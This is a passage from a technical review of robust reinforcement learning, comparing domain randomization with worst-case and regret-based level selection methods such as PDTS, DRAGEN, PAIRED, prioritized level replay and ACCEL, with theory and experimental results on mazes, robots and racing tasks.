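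The tests without an adaptation phase are closer to ordinary domain randomization, and in them the worst-half method did well on one task and poorly on another. On the robot arm, both it and MPTS improved the tail and the average. In the landing game, where levels differ in the strength of the main engine, the worst-half method had a poor average and was among the lowest scorers on the worst 10 percent of levels, which it was meant to improve. MPTS beat uniform sampling in the tail of that game by more than 20 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute the worst-half method's failure to oversampling levels that no policy can solve, the same problem the hopper had with the overpowered adversary.

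Choosing from a larger pool of candidate levels can hurt training, even though the pool contains harder levels and takes almost no compute to screen. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust*, found that MPTS collapsed on a walker task when the pool was eight times the size of the training batch. The selected levels had bunched together. As a simplified example, suppose that difficulty rises steadily with mass, that masses are spread evenly from 0.5 to 2 times normal, and that each update uses 16 levels. The hardest 16 out of 32 have masses above about 1.25 times normal. The hardest 16 out of 1,024 all have masses above about 1.97 times normal, so the policy trains on nearly identical robots. Qu and colleagues prove that the selected levels must bunch together in the limit whenever difficulty has a single peak.

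Their remedy, PDTS, scores a whole batch at once. If $\hat\ell_i$ is the predicted badness of level $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its list of physical parameters, the program looks for the batch with the highest value of

$$\sum_i \hat\ell_i+\gamma\sum_{i,j}\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2.$$

The second sum rewards batches whose levels lie far apart, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this reward. PDTS also uses a single random draw from the prediction network instead of an average plus an uncertainty bonus, which is simpler and adds some useful randomness. With these changes, a pool 64 times the batch size worked.

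In three robot and game tasks with ordinary domain randomization, PDTS achieved at least 8 percent higher return than uniform sampling on the worst tenth of levels, and 73 percent higher in the landing game. These percentages don't compare well across tasks because they depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Average return was no lower with PDTS. On a task where an arm pushes an object, PDTS needed 2.4 times fewer training steps to match the best average return that uniform sampling reached.

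Qu and colleagues also ran all the samplers on top of PEARL, a standard meta-reinforcement-learning algorithm, using two tasks from the RoML experiments. The table gives the average return over the worst 5 percent of levels.

| Half-cheetah task | PEARL alone | RoML | MPTS | PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying body | 847 | 855 | 945 | 993 |
| Varying mass | 1,118 | 1,197 | 1,209 | 1,296 |

The standard errors range from 26 to 59, so RoML's advantage over PEARL on the first task is within the noise, but PDTS clearly outperforms PEARL on both tasks.

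These results support focusing on bad cases, but not exclusively. MPTS reserves some training for levels whose difficulty is uncertain, PDTS rewards variety, and the method that simply takes the worst half is the least reliable of the three. The two papers share several authors and most of their tasks, so they aren't independent confirmation. Both samplers also need levels that can be described by a short list of numbers, with difficulty that changes smoothly with those numbers.

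### Hard objects that still look real

Mass can be varied as a single number, but a designer who wants a robot arm to grasp unfamiliar objects has no obvious list of parameters for varying their shape. One form of domain randomization for this task joins simple shapes at random, which produces varied objects but few that resemble real kitchen items. An adversary with the same freedom could do worse, by producing objects that are hard to grasp only because they are unrealistic.

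Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, restrict the adversary to plausible objects. Their method, DRAGEN, trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress each object into a short code and rebuild it from the code. Small changes to a code usually give another believable object. A further network predicts from the code how hard the object is for the current policy. For grasping, they define difficulty as the lowest friction at which the grasp succeeds, since an object that the robot can lift even when it is slippery is an easy one. To make a hard object, the program starts from the code $z_0$ of a real one and adjusts it to increase

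$$\tilde C(z)-\lambda\lVert z-z_0\rVert,$$

where $\tilde C(z)$ is the predicted difficulty and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away from the original. A mug might come back with a smaller opening. The new objects join the training set, the policy trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats 30 times.

Ren and Majumdar also limit how fast the difficulty predictor's output can change as an object's code changes, so objects of very different difficulty must have codes that are far apart. Without this limit, the distance between codes may have little to do with the task, and the program can end up changing features such as color instead of difficulty.

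The researchers tested the finished policies on a real arm with 40 household objects, using three training runs per method. Policies trained with DRAGEN picked up 97.5, 97.5 and 95 percent of the objects. Policies trained with random shapes picked up 90 percent in each run, and policies trained with no added objects picked up between 82.5 and 85 percent. DRAGEN's lead over randomization is only two or three objects out of 40 per run, though it did better in every run. The gap reflects the realism of the added objects as well as their difficulty. Even on the original training objects, policies trained with random shapes had a success rate of 0.866, compared with 0.890 for policies trained with no added objects and 0.911 for DRAGEN. DRAGEN also took less time, about six hours against eight, because the random shapes are made by chaining pieces together, which requires a check that the pieces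 overlap.

Another experiment better separates realism from difficulty. A pendulum with a camera on it has to swing upright by looking at a backdrop, which in one version is a handwritten digit. Ren and Majumdar replaced DRAGEN's search with random changes to the codes of roughly the same size. The normalized reward fell from 0.842 to 0.755 on the digit 6 but barely changed on the digit 3, from 0.787 to 0.785. Overall, the random version did about as well as ordinary image noise. The search for difficulty therefore seems to matter, but the random version also lacked the difficulty predictor that shapes DRAGEN's codes, which may account for part of the loss.

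In a second version of the pendulum task, the backdrop shows a colored ellipse. DRAGEN scored 0.05 to 0.07 higher than training without added images when the ellipse changed size or position, but 0.03 lower when nothing changed (0.858 against 0.892). The gain outweighs the loss for a robot that will meet unfamiliar scenes.

### What can be proved for a linear system

None of these experiments explains when a worst-case design should lose to an average one. There is an answer for a much simpler kind of control problem, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus noise:

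$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t.$$

The cost at each step is a weighted sum of squares that penalises control effort and distance from zero. Engineers call this the linear quadratic problem. When they know $A$ and $B$, they can calculate the best controller exactly.

In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) study the case where $A$ and $B$ are unknown. The engineer runs $N$ experiments on the real system, estimates the $d$ unknown entries, and draws a confidence region around the estimate. The engineer can then design a controller in three ways. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as the truth. Domain randomization minimises the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the confidence region. Robust control minimises the largest regret over the region, where regret is the gap between the controller's cost and the best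 achievable cost. Fujinami and colleagues note that robust control usually minimises the worst cost itself, but they use regret because it simplifies the analysis.

Two matrices determine how fast the excess cost on the real system falls as data accumulate. $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much one experiment reveals about each unknown entry, so $F^{-1}$ is large where the data leave much uncertainty. $H$ measures how much a mistake matters. If $K(\theta)$ is the best controller for a system with parameters $\theta$, $C(K,\theta)$ is the cost of controller $K$ on that system, and $\theta^*$ is the truth, then

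$$H=\nabla^2_\theta\,C\big(K(\theta),\theta^*\big)\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*}.$$

A large entry in $H$ means that designing for a slightly wrong parameter makes the controller much worse. The product $HF^{-1}$ therefore combines how uncertain each parameter is with how costly it is to get wrong. Up to constant factors, the leading terms of the bounds on excess cost are

$$\text{randomization: }\frac{\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N},\qquad\text{robust control: }\frac{d\,\lVert HF^{-1}\rVert}{N}.$$

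The trace, tr, is the sum of the eigenvalues, and when both matrices are diagonal, the norm is the largest eigenvalue. Suppose there are four unknown parameters, with eigenvalues 10, 1, 1 and 1. The trace is 13, while $d$ times the norm is 4 × 10 = 40, because the second bound counts every parameter as if it were the most damaging one. The two terms would be the same if all four eigenvalues were equal, so the difference is greatest when one kind of error matters far more than the rest.

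The full bounds multiply these terms by different constants, 40 for randomization and 64 for robust control, and add terms for the confidence level. The figures 13 and 40 therefore compare only the leading terms and are not predicted costs. Randomization and certainty equivalence both achieve the best possible rate, up to a constant. The slower rate for robust control is only an upper bound. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control really is this slow, but nobody has proved a lower bound that confirms it.

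With few experiments, the advantage can go the other way. Each bound applies only after enough data have come in, and robust control can need much less. Fujinami and colleagues give an example with a single unknown number:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t+w_t,$$

with a true value of $a=1.05$ and a cost per step of $x^2+1000u^2$. Left alone, the state grows by 5 percent at every step. If the estimate is 1.01, certainty equivalence gives the controller $u=-0.0424x$. That would hold a system with $a=1.01$, but the real state still grows by about 0.8 percent per step, and the long-run cost is infinite. A controller that has to cope with every value in a range containing 1.05 can't make this mistake.

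The same example shows what caution costs. Suppose the data place $a$ somewhere between 0.90 and 1.12. For a controller $u=-gx$ and noise with variance 1, the average cost is

$$\frac{1+1000g^2}{1-(a-g)^2}$$

as long as $a-g$ lies between −1 and 1. Minimising the average over the range gives $g\approx0.151$, and minimising the largest gap gives $g\approx0.164$.

| True value of $a$ | Best possible cost | Randomization | Smallest worst gap |
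|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 112 | 124 | 130 |
| 1.12 | 259 | 387 | 325 |

The worst-gap controller pushes harder than it needs to at 1.05, which makes its result 6 worse. At the edge of the range, the same push makes its result 62 better. Which controller is better depends on how likely the edge is and how bad a failure there would be.

Randomization does fairly well at the edge of the range here because the average rules out any controller that fails there. A controller that lost control on any part of the range would have an infinite average loss. This doesn't carry over to most robot learning, because in most simulated tasks a fall only ends the attempt and the loss is limited. A policy can then give up on the heaviest robots and still have a good average, as policy A did with the third maze.

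In simulations of a system with three state variables, randomization and robust control both kept the system stable with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. With more data, randomization improved faster than robust control and caught up with certainty equivalence. Randomization's advantage with little data is unproven. The theory also assumes that the real system is linear and, with high probability, lies inside the confidence region, whereas robot designers often use randomization because they doubt that their simulator contains the real robot at all.

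### How wide the range should be

In the linear problem, the range of systems shrinks as data come in. A robot designer usually sets the range by hand, and may be tempted to make it very wide to be safe. The last example shows the price. If $a$ could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8, the controller with the lowest average cost would have a cost of about 800 at the true value of 1.05, seven times the best possible. With the narrower range it was 124. Nothing has gone wrong with the learning here, because the formula gives the best controller for each range exactly. A single fixed response that copes with very different systems has to be a poor fit for most of them. (A policy that can work out from its recent experience which system it is in doesn't have to settle for one response, and meta-reinforcement learning takes advantage of this.)

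Learning adds its own difficulties. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three quite different algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, with either no randomization or one of four ranges of randomization. The narrowest range varied body mass from 0.85 to 1.15 times normal, and the widest from 0.5 to 1.8 times, with similar changes to damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. One set of tests stayed within the narrowest range. Another used masses from 0.70 to 0.85 and from 1.15 to 1.30 times normal, which only the two widest ranges covered fully.

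Randomization often helped, but widening the range did not consistently help more. In tests near normal conditions, the narrowest range often beat no randomization, and wider ranges could lose part of that gain. The two widest ranges covered every condition in the shifted tests but did not consistently beat the two narrower ones there. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, the narrowest range did well with all three algorithms, although every shifted test lay outside it. Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wide range makes the problem harder to learn and leaves less practice for each part of it.

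They report transfer results only for the best training runs in each condition. These results show how well policies can transfer at each range width when training goes well, but not how often it goes badly, a serious omission if wide ranges make learning less stable. All the tests took place in simulation. Even so, the results agree with those for the half-cheetah, which did worse under domain randomization until its friction range changed. Poor transfer doesn't necessarily mean that the range was too narrow.

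When the range of robots is very wide, the worst tenth consists mostly of extreme ones. If the range includes impossible or irrelevant settings, domain randomization trains on them part of the time, while training on the worst tenth can use them nearly all the time. The argument for focusing on bad cases is therefore stronger when the designer has good reasons for the limits of the range.

### A comparison of 20 algorithms

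Most papers on robust training test a new method on tasks that its inventors chose. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a library that runs 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones through a common set of tests. The main comparison covers 20 of them under 220 altered conditions in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Some of the algorithms learn by interacting with a simulator and others only from recorded data. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds, froze the policy, and ran it for 20 episodes in each condition. On the walking tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert policy.

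They sorted the conditions into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe by 0.6 or 1.4. The robust methods outperformed the standard ones at every level, but their lead narrowed from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the most severe, and both groups got worse as the changes grew. For domain randomization, an obvious explanation is that training on the walking tasks varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10 percent either way, so every test beyond the mildest level lay outside the training range.

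Part of the lead also comes from the underlying learning algorithms. The methods that alter the simulated physics, including domain randomization and the adversary that pushes the robot, scored 9.6 points above the average of all the standard algorithms. When Chen and colleagues compared methods in this group with the same algorithms without robust training, the gain was 6.6 points.

Separate tests on the hopper examined one kind of change at a time. The changes to its physics included a motor at 80 percent strength, a motor that weakened gradually, and occasional shoves of 60 newtons. Domain randomization performed best under these physics changes, ahead of the pushing adversary and every other method that learned in the simulator. It also performed best when commands or observations arrived a few milliseconds late.

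Broad training's apparent win may come partly from the learning algorithms, which differed between the two methods. Chen and colleagues built domain randomization on SAC, which stores past experience and reuses it. They built the pushing adversary on PPO and TRPO, which learn only from recent attempts. SAC trained for one million steps and the other two for two million, to make up for their slower learning. In the library's results, algorithms that reuse experience generally score higher on the walking tasks, with or without robust training. Randomized SAC could therefore beat an adversary with PPO because SAC suits the hopper better. The delay results make this more plausible, since the randomized policy came first in those tests even though it had never trained with delays.

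The range of disturbances also differed. The hopper's adversary could push its foot with at most 5 newtons, far less than the shoves in the test. A stronger adversary might have prepared the policy better, or made the task impossible to learn. A fair comparison would run each method with both SAC and PPO, give them equal training, and try several widths of randomization and strengths of adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues did use one learning algorithm throughout, and their results varied from robot to robot.

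If the return leaves out damage to the robot, a policy trained with either approach can also damage it and still have high average and worst-case returns. In one of the library's more realistic tasks, a simulated arm had to open a drawer while friction, mass, damping or delay went beyond the training range. With domain randomization on PPO, the arm succeeded in nearly every episode but exceeded the limit on joint strain in all of them. A method that combined randomization with a penalty for uncertain safety outcomes succeeded just as often and stayed within the limit in 84 percent of episodes.

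## Does choosing the highest-regret levels solve the problem?

An adversary trained to maximize regret is rewarded only on levels where some other policy would do better than the current one, so it gains nothing from the impossible levels that ruined the hopper's training. In a maze with a sealed goal, the best achievable return is 0 and the policy gets 0, so the regret is 0. In a maze that the policy always solves, both returns are 1 and the regret is again 0.

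Measuring regret exactly requires an optimal policy for each level. Researchers developed the main methods for approximating it between 2020 and 2022, and current methods still build on them, though some of the early results have held up better than others.

### Two agents and a level builder

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), introduced by Dennis and colleagues in 2020, uses a rival agent in place of a perfect policy. It trains three networks at once. The protagonist is the policy the designer wants. The antagonist is the rival, which has the same abilities and the same task. The adversary builds the levels that both agents attempt.

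In the maze task, the adversary starts each round with an empty grid of 13 by 13 squares. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks one at a time, and it sees the whole unfinished maze before each choice. It also receives a list of random numbers, which lets it build a different maze each time. Both agents then attempt the finished maze several times. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

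$$\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}}_\theta=\max_{\tau^A}U_\theta(\tau^A)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U_\theta(\tau^P)\big],$$

where $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are single attempts by the antagonist and the protagonist. The adversary and the antagonist both receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. The program updates all three networks and the next round begins.

The adversary and the antagonist therefore share an objective. If the adversary seals off the goal, the antagonist and the protagonist both score 0, and the adversary gets no reward. It is rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist can solve and that the protagonist fails or solves more slowly.

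In a given maze, neither agent can affect the other's return, so each can improve its regret-based reward only by raising its own return. Dennis and colleagues therefore also tried giving both agents the ordinary maze reward and using regret only for the adversary. Protagonists trained this way learned to solve longer mazes, perhaps because regret is a noisy reward that changes with the other agent's luck. In the transfer tests described below, all three networks trained on regret.

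PAIRED can also produce a curriculum that starts with easy mazes. An agent that reached the goal at step $M$ out of a possible $T$ received a reward of $1-0.9M/T$, so faster solutions received higher rewards. Suppose that $T$ is 250, the protagonist fails everywhere, and the antagonist always takes the shortest route. The antagonist's reward is 0.93 in a maze that takes 20 steps and 0.46 in one that takes 150. The protagonist gets 0 in both, so the adversary's reward, which is the regret, is about twice as large for the short maze. Once the protagonist can solve the short maze in 25 steps, the regret there falls to about 0.02, and the long maze gives the adversary a larger reward. In their blog post *PAIRED*, Jaques and Dennis (2021) explain the curriculum by saying that the adversary looks for the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, and has to find a slightly harder one each time the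 protagonist catches up.

This argument depends on the bonus for speed. With a flat reward of 1 for reaching the goal, failing a short maze produces the same regret as failing a long one. The adversary then earns no more by choosing the short maze, unless the antagonist can't yet solve the long one. In the experiments, which did include the bonus, PAIRED's protagonists solved longer and longer mazes during training. Protagonists trained with domain randomization or against a lowest-return adversary did not.

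The adversary also has to build some solvable mazes at the start of training. Dennis and colleagues tried a version in which it went through the grid square by square, choosing whether to place the agent, the goal, a block or nothing. They suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Regret is then 0 nearly everywhere, so the adversary gets no reward for impossible mazes but also no signal about how to improve. The mazes solved in this version had an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the original.

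### What the theorems guarantee

Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. One is that a single policy exists that succeeds on every level where any policy can. The other is that success and failure are clearly separate. Every achievable return must be either a success, between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, or a failure, between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, and the gap between the two ranges must be wider than either range:

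$$S_{\min}-F_{\max}>S_{\max}-S_{\min},\qquad S_{\min}-F_{\max}>F_{\max}-F_{\min}.$$

The proof compares policies by their largest regret. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level always has a regret smaller than the gap, because its return and the best return are both successes on a solvable level and both failures on an unsolvable one. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it can't be the minimax-regret policy.

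The maze reward doesn't meet the condition on returns. Returns for success range from 0.1 to nearly 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the gap between the slowest success and failure is only 0.1. A policy that fails in a maze where the best return is 0.2 has a regret of 0.2 there. Wasting 60 steps in another maze gives slightly more regret, so a policy that minimises its largest regret could fail in the first maze to avoid the delay in the second. Replacing the 0.9 in the reward formula with any positive number below 0.5 would meet the condition and preserve the guarantee. Short mazes would still give higher returns, which can produce the curriculum.

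Dennis and colleagues also prove that the protagonist in PAIRED's training game is a minimax-regret policy if two conditions hold. The first is that the three players have reached a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The second is that the antagonist and adversary are making the best joint response to the protagonist. The proof treats the antagonist and adversary as one player. Whatever that player gains, the protagonist loses, so the standard minimax theorem for two-player games applies.

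The joint-response condition matters because the adversary and antagonist can reach a point where neither can improve alone, although both could gain by changing together. Suppose the antagonist has never learned to follow long corridors. The adversary gains nothing by building them because the antagonist would fail, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to follow them because the adversary never builds any. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which guarantees little if the antagonist is weak. They also tested two versions of PAIRED in which the agent with the best result on a level served as the antagonist, so the adversary had no fixed partner. The resulting policies did worse in new mazes than those from the original method, but better than those from domain randomization or lowest-return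 training.

Training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that every player has already found its best response. In training, three networks improve in small steps, and each step changes the problem the other two are solving, so they can keep adapting to one another without converging. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues observed a mild form of this in PAIRED (*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, 2021). The adversary's reward fell as the protagonist adapted, then rose when the adversary found a new weakness. Even at an equilibrium, a policy can stop improving on levels whose regret is below the maximum.

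### The labyrinth test

Dennis and colleagues tested whether the curriculum was useful by running the trained policies, without further training, in hand-designed mazes. The policies saw only a 5 by 5 patch of the grid at a time. In Labyrinth, the agent has to follow a long spiral to the goal, and in Maze, it has to back out of dead ends. They trained five policies with each method, using different random seeds, and each policy made ten attempts.

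| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Lowest-return adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

The sample is small. Eighteen percent is nine successes out of fifty, and all nine could have come from a single policy.

The comparison with domain randomization has a more serious problem. Jiang and colleagues point out that the randomized mazes in this experiment had a budget of 25 blocks, while the adversary could place 50. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. The random mazes now contained enough structure to teach good navigation, and after 500 million steps of training on them, policies solved most of the test mazes on nearly every attempt. The original zeros therefore show only that sparse random mazes prepare a policy poorly for a labyrinth. The range of the random levels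 made much of the difference, as it did with the half-cheetah's friction.

### Selecting from random levels

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) finds useful levels without training a builder. It draws levels at random, scores each one after the policy attempts it, and returns more often to those with high scores.

Their original score measured prediction error rather than estimating regret. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a network to predict the return from each situation, and the score is the average size of that network's errors during an attempt. The errors become small in mazes that the policy always or never solves, because the network learns to predict the outcome. They are larger in mazes that the policy solves on only some attempts.

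Before each attempt, the program either draws a new level or replays an old one. Let $\mathrm{rank}_i$ be the position of level $i$ when the program sorts the levels by score, $c$ the number of attempts so far, and $C_i$ the attempt on which level $i$ last appeared. When the program replays a level, it chooses level $i$ with probability

$$P_i=(1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j(1/\mathrm{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}}+\rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j(c-C_j)}.$$

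$\beta$ controls how strongly the program favors high scores. At 0.1, the value in the main experiments, the second-ranked level gets about a thousandth of the weight of the first. The term multiplied by $\rho$ brings back levels that haven't appeared for a long time, whose scores may be out of date because the policy has changed. The method improved results only when it used both the scores and this term.

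The main test was Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. The policies trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. Average return on the new levels was 28 percent higher with prioritized replay than with uniform sampling from the same 200 levels. Much of this gain came from one game, BigFish, where return nearly tripled. The average gain over the other 15 games was about 17 percent, and return did not improve in Procgen's maze game.

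On a separate navigation task with obstructed paths, replay from 6,000 levels gave better test results than uniform sampling from about 4 billion. For roughly the first 4,000 updates, however, the method hardly found a useful order of levels. This is weaker evidence than the Procgen result because each method had only three training runs.

### Throwing away half the experience

Jiang and colleagues showed that PAIRED's equilibrium argument also applies to selection. An adversary can maximise regret by choosing among existing levels as well as by building new ones. Original prioritized replay doesn't fully qualify, because the policy also learns from every new random level. Suppose that a share $p$ of training uses levels selected for regret and the rest uses random ones, with returns between $B^-$ and $B^+$. At equilibrium, the policy's largest regret can then exceed the lowest possible value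 by as much as

$$2(B^+-B^-)(1-p).$$

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half of training uses random levels, this bound is 1. It guarantees nothing, because regret can't exceed 1.

The robust version of prioritized replay runs the policy on each new level only to score the level, then discards the experience. The policy learns only from selected levels, so $p$ is effectively 1 and the bound falls to 0. The robust version also replaces the original score with rough estimates of regret. One estimate is the highest return the policy has achieved on a level minus the current estimate of its return there.

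This gives a stronger guarantee from less training data, but the guarantee still applies only at equilibrium. The method also can't select a level that the random generator never produces.

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods in mazes and in a car-racing game. In the maze experiment, they allowed at most 25 blocks because the test was too easy to separate the methods with 50. In the racing game, policies trained on random closed tracks and then drove 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. The table shows average returns over ten training runs. Only the maze experiment included the lowest-return adversary.

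| Test | Domain randomization | Lowest-return adversary | PAIRED | Original replay | Robust replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average of eight maze tests | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average of 20 racing tracks | 341 | – | 19 | 408 | 534 |

Robust replay did best in both settings, even though in the racing game it learned from half as much experience as original replay. On many tracks it also had the highest minimum return over ten attempts, which is closer to what minimax regret is meant to improve. PAIRED did worse than domain randomization on average in both settings.

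Choosing high-regret levels takes considerably more computation than choosing levels at random. Training for 250 million steps in the mazes took about 40 hours with domain randomization, 100 with the replay methods, and 160 with PAIRED. Jiang and colleagues didn't report how well randomization would have done with 100 hours of training and 25 blocks.

### Why random search beat a trained builder

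PAIRED's failure in the racing game points to a weakness in measuring regret as the performance gap between two agents. The adversary found simple tracks on which the antagonist drove better, and training on them made the protagonist steadily worse, until it could no longer drive well even on the game's original, easier tracks. The adversary is rewarded for any gap between the two agents, including one that opens because the protagonist has got worse.

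Jiang and colleagues also tested a hybrid in which PAIRED's adversary proposed the tracks and robust replay selected among them. The hybrid's average return was 293, compared with 19 for PAIRED alone, 341 for domain randomization, and 534 for robust replay with randomly proposed tracks. Selection improved returns for both the adversary's tracks and the random ones, so the trained adversary appears to have been the main problem.

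The builder is itself hard to train. It receives a regret score only after making the dozens of choices that complete a level, and the score doesn't show which block mattered. It also improves gradually, while the protagonist keeps changing. A selection method can react as soon as it scores a level, by storing that level or dropping one whose score is no longer high.

Random search also tries many mazes. An attempt lasts at most 250 steps, so 250 million steps allow at least a million attempts. About half of these were on new random mazes, and the program kept the best 4,000, less than 1 percent of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret may depend on only a few features of a level. If so, many different mazes would share the features that make a level useful, and random search would often find such mazes.

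This advantage should shrink as useful levels become more specific. Suppose a useful maze needs blocks in ten particular squares. If 25 blocks are placed at random on 169 squares, the chance that they fill all ten is less than one in a billion. Random search would almost certainly never generate such a maze, so selection could not choose it.

### Editing levels that already work

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which changes good levels a little at a time instead of always drawing new ones.

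In the maze task, ACCEL starts with empty rooms. After the policy trains on a stored level, ACCEL edits that level by adding or removing a few blocks or moving the goal. It then runs the policy on the edited level without training it, estimates the regret, and stores the level if the estimate is high. A ten-block wall can form over many rounds of edits if enough of the intermediate mazes also have high regret.

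ACCEL assumes that small edits usually change regret only slightly. But a single block can seal off a goal and cut the regret to zero. ACCEL discards such a level and can try another edit, so it can still work even if some edits break the assumption.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the trained policies in mazes of 51 by 51 squares, where an attempt could last more than 5,000 steps. ACCEL's policies solved 53 percent and robust replay's solved 25 percent, while PAIRED, domain randomization and lowest-return training failed. The randomized mazes contained up to 60 blocks, so the objection about sparse mazes doesn't apply. The successful policies roughly followed the left-hand wall, a rule that works in any maze whose walls are all connected. They had evidently learned a general method, which explains how they solved mazes far larger than any in training.

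In a second task, a two-legged robot crossed rough ground described by eight numbers, such as the height of stumps and the width of pits. ACCEL reached nearly 75 percent of the best possible score across five test terrains, almost three times as much as robust replay, the next best method. Parker-Holder and colleagues think much of the random terrain was too hard to learn from. Policies trained on it may have learned to stand still, which avoids the penalty for falling.

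These comparisons gave each method the same number of policy updates. That favors ACCEL and robust replay over domain randomization, because the attempts they use only for scoring are not counted. ACCEL also started with simple levels, while robust replay did not. When Parker-Holder and colleagues tested editing and the simple start separately, editing improved results in both tasks. The simple start mattered more for the walking robot than in the mazes, so part of ACCEL's success with the robot came from starting on easy ground.

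### How much an easy start explains

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, tested this on five simulated four-legged robots. They described each terrain by eight numbers covering slopes, stairs, bumps, trenches and blocks. They compared 14 training methods, running each with five seeds. All methods used the same learning algorithm and the same number of simulation steps for the main policy.

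Three of the methods were forms of domain randomization. One drew terrain from the full range, one reduced every terrain to a tenth of its difficulty, and one gave each terrain a random difficulty. Another method, common in robotics, was a hand-designed curriculum that moved a robot to harder terrain when it succeeded and to easier terrain when it did badly. The table gives success rates in percent on stairs, slopes, trenches and other structured terrain that none of the policies trained on.

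| Robot | Full range | Easy only | Mixed difficulty | PAIRED | Robust replay | ACCEL | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 52.5 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 50.4 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 58.9 |
| Go1 | 30.2 | 38.6 | 42.5 | 37.3 | 38.3 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| Go2 | 20.4 | 23.8 | 27.4 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 33.4 | 27.7 |
| Barkour | 22.3 | 28.3 | 34.2 | 27.1 | 37.0 | 38.3 | 42.8 |
| Spot | 9.9 | 8.0 | 11.8 | 14.9 | 10.2 | 17.1 | 11.9 |

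Much of the apparent advantage of choosing high-regret levels over broad training came from comparing them with a badly chosen range. ACCEL and robust replay both beat full-range randomization on every robot, though robust replay led by only 0.3 points on Spot. But random terrain of mixed difficulty, which ignores the policy's results, beat robust replay on four of the five robots. It also scored within about 6 points of ACCEL on every robot and slightly beat it on W01-TEK.

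The full range was a poor choice because most of it was too hard. On Go2, Barkour and Spot, no method solved more than 5 percent of random levels at full difficulty, and a robot training on such terrain spends most of its time falling over.

ACCEL gained something beyond its easy start, beating easy-only randomization on all five robots in the table by 2 to 10 points. But on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, easy-only randomization scored higher than ACCEL on Go1, Go2 and Barkour. ACCEL's editing and selection helped with structured obstacles, but an easy start was enough for mild terrain. The ladder, which does not estimate regret, had the highest success rate in the table on three robots, though its lead on two of them was under a point.

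PAIRED remained unreliable even though it used twice as much simulation, since the antagonist's attempts didn't count towards the limit. Gilewicz and colleagues also tried versions in which the protagonist and antagonist learn partly by copying each other. One version scored 23.2 percent on structured terrain with Spot, the best of all 14 methods, but only 0.1 percent with Go2.

### What later methods kept

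Copying between the agents comes from *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), which tried to make PAIRED's trained builder more dependable. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) returns to generating levels and keeps the minimax-regret objective and the guarantee at equilibrium.

Other methods kept the store of past levels. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to traffic scenarios, replaying some and drawing others at random, taking into account how long ago each one last appeared. When the store is full, the program drops the lowest-ranked scenarios. Regret has proved easier to replace than the store. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, partly because exact regret can't feasibly be computed in complex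 environments. *TRACED* (2025) keeps regret as the target but tries to approximate it better.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts PAIRED's comparison between two agents to a single language model. The model writes small interactive programs for itself to solve, with a hint for each one. It attempts each program with and without the hint, and the difference in return is the estimate of regret. If a task is impossible even with the hint, or easy without it, the difference is zero and the model gets no reward for writing it. This method needs no antagonist, but it can estimate high regret on a task with nothing to learn if the hint reveals something that no policy could have worked out, such as an arbitrary password.

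## Do practical methods find the levels they are meant to find?

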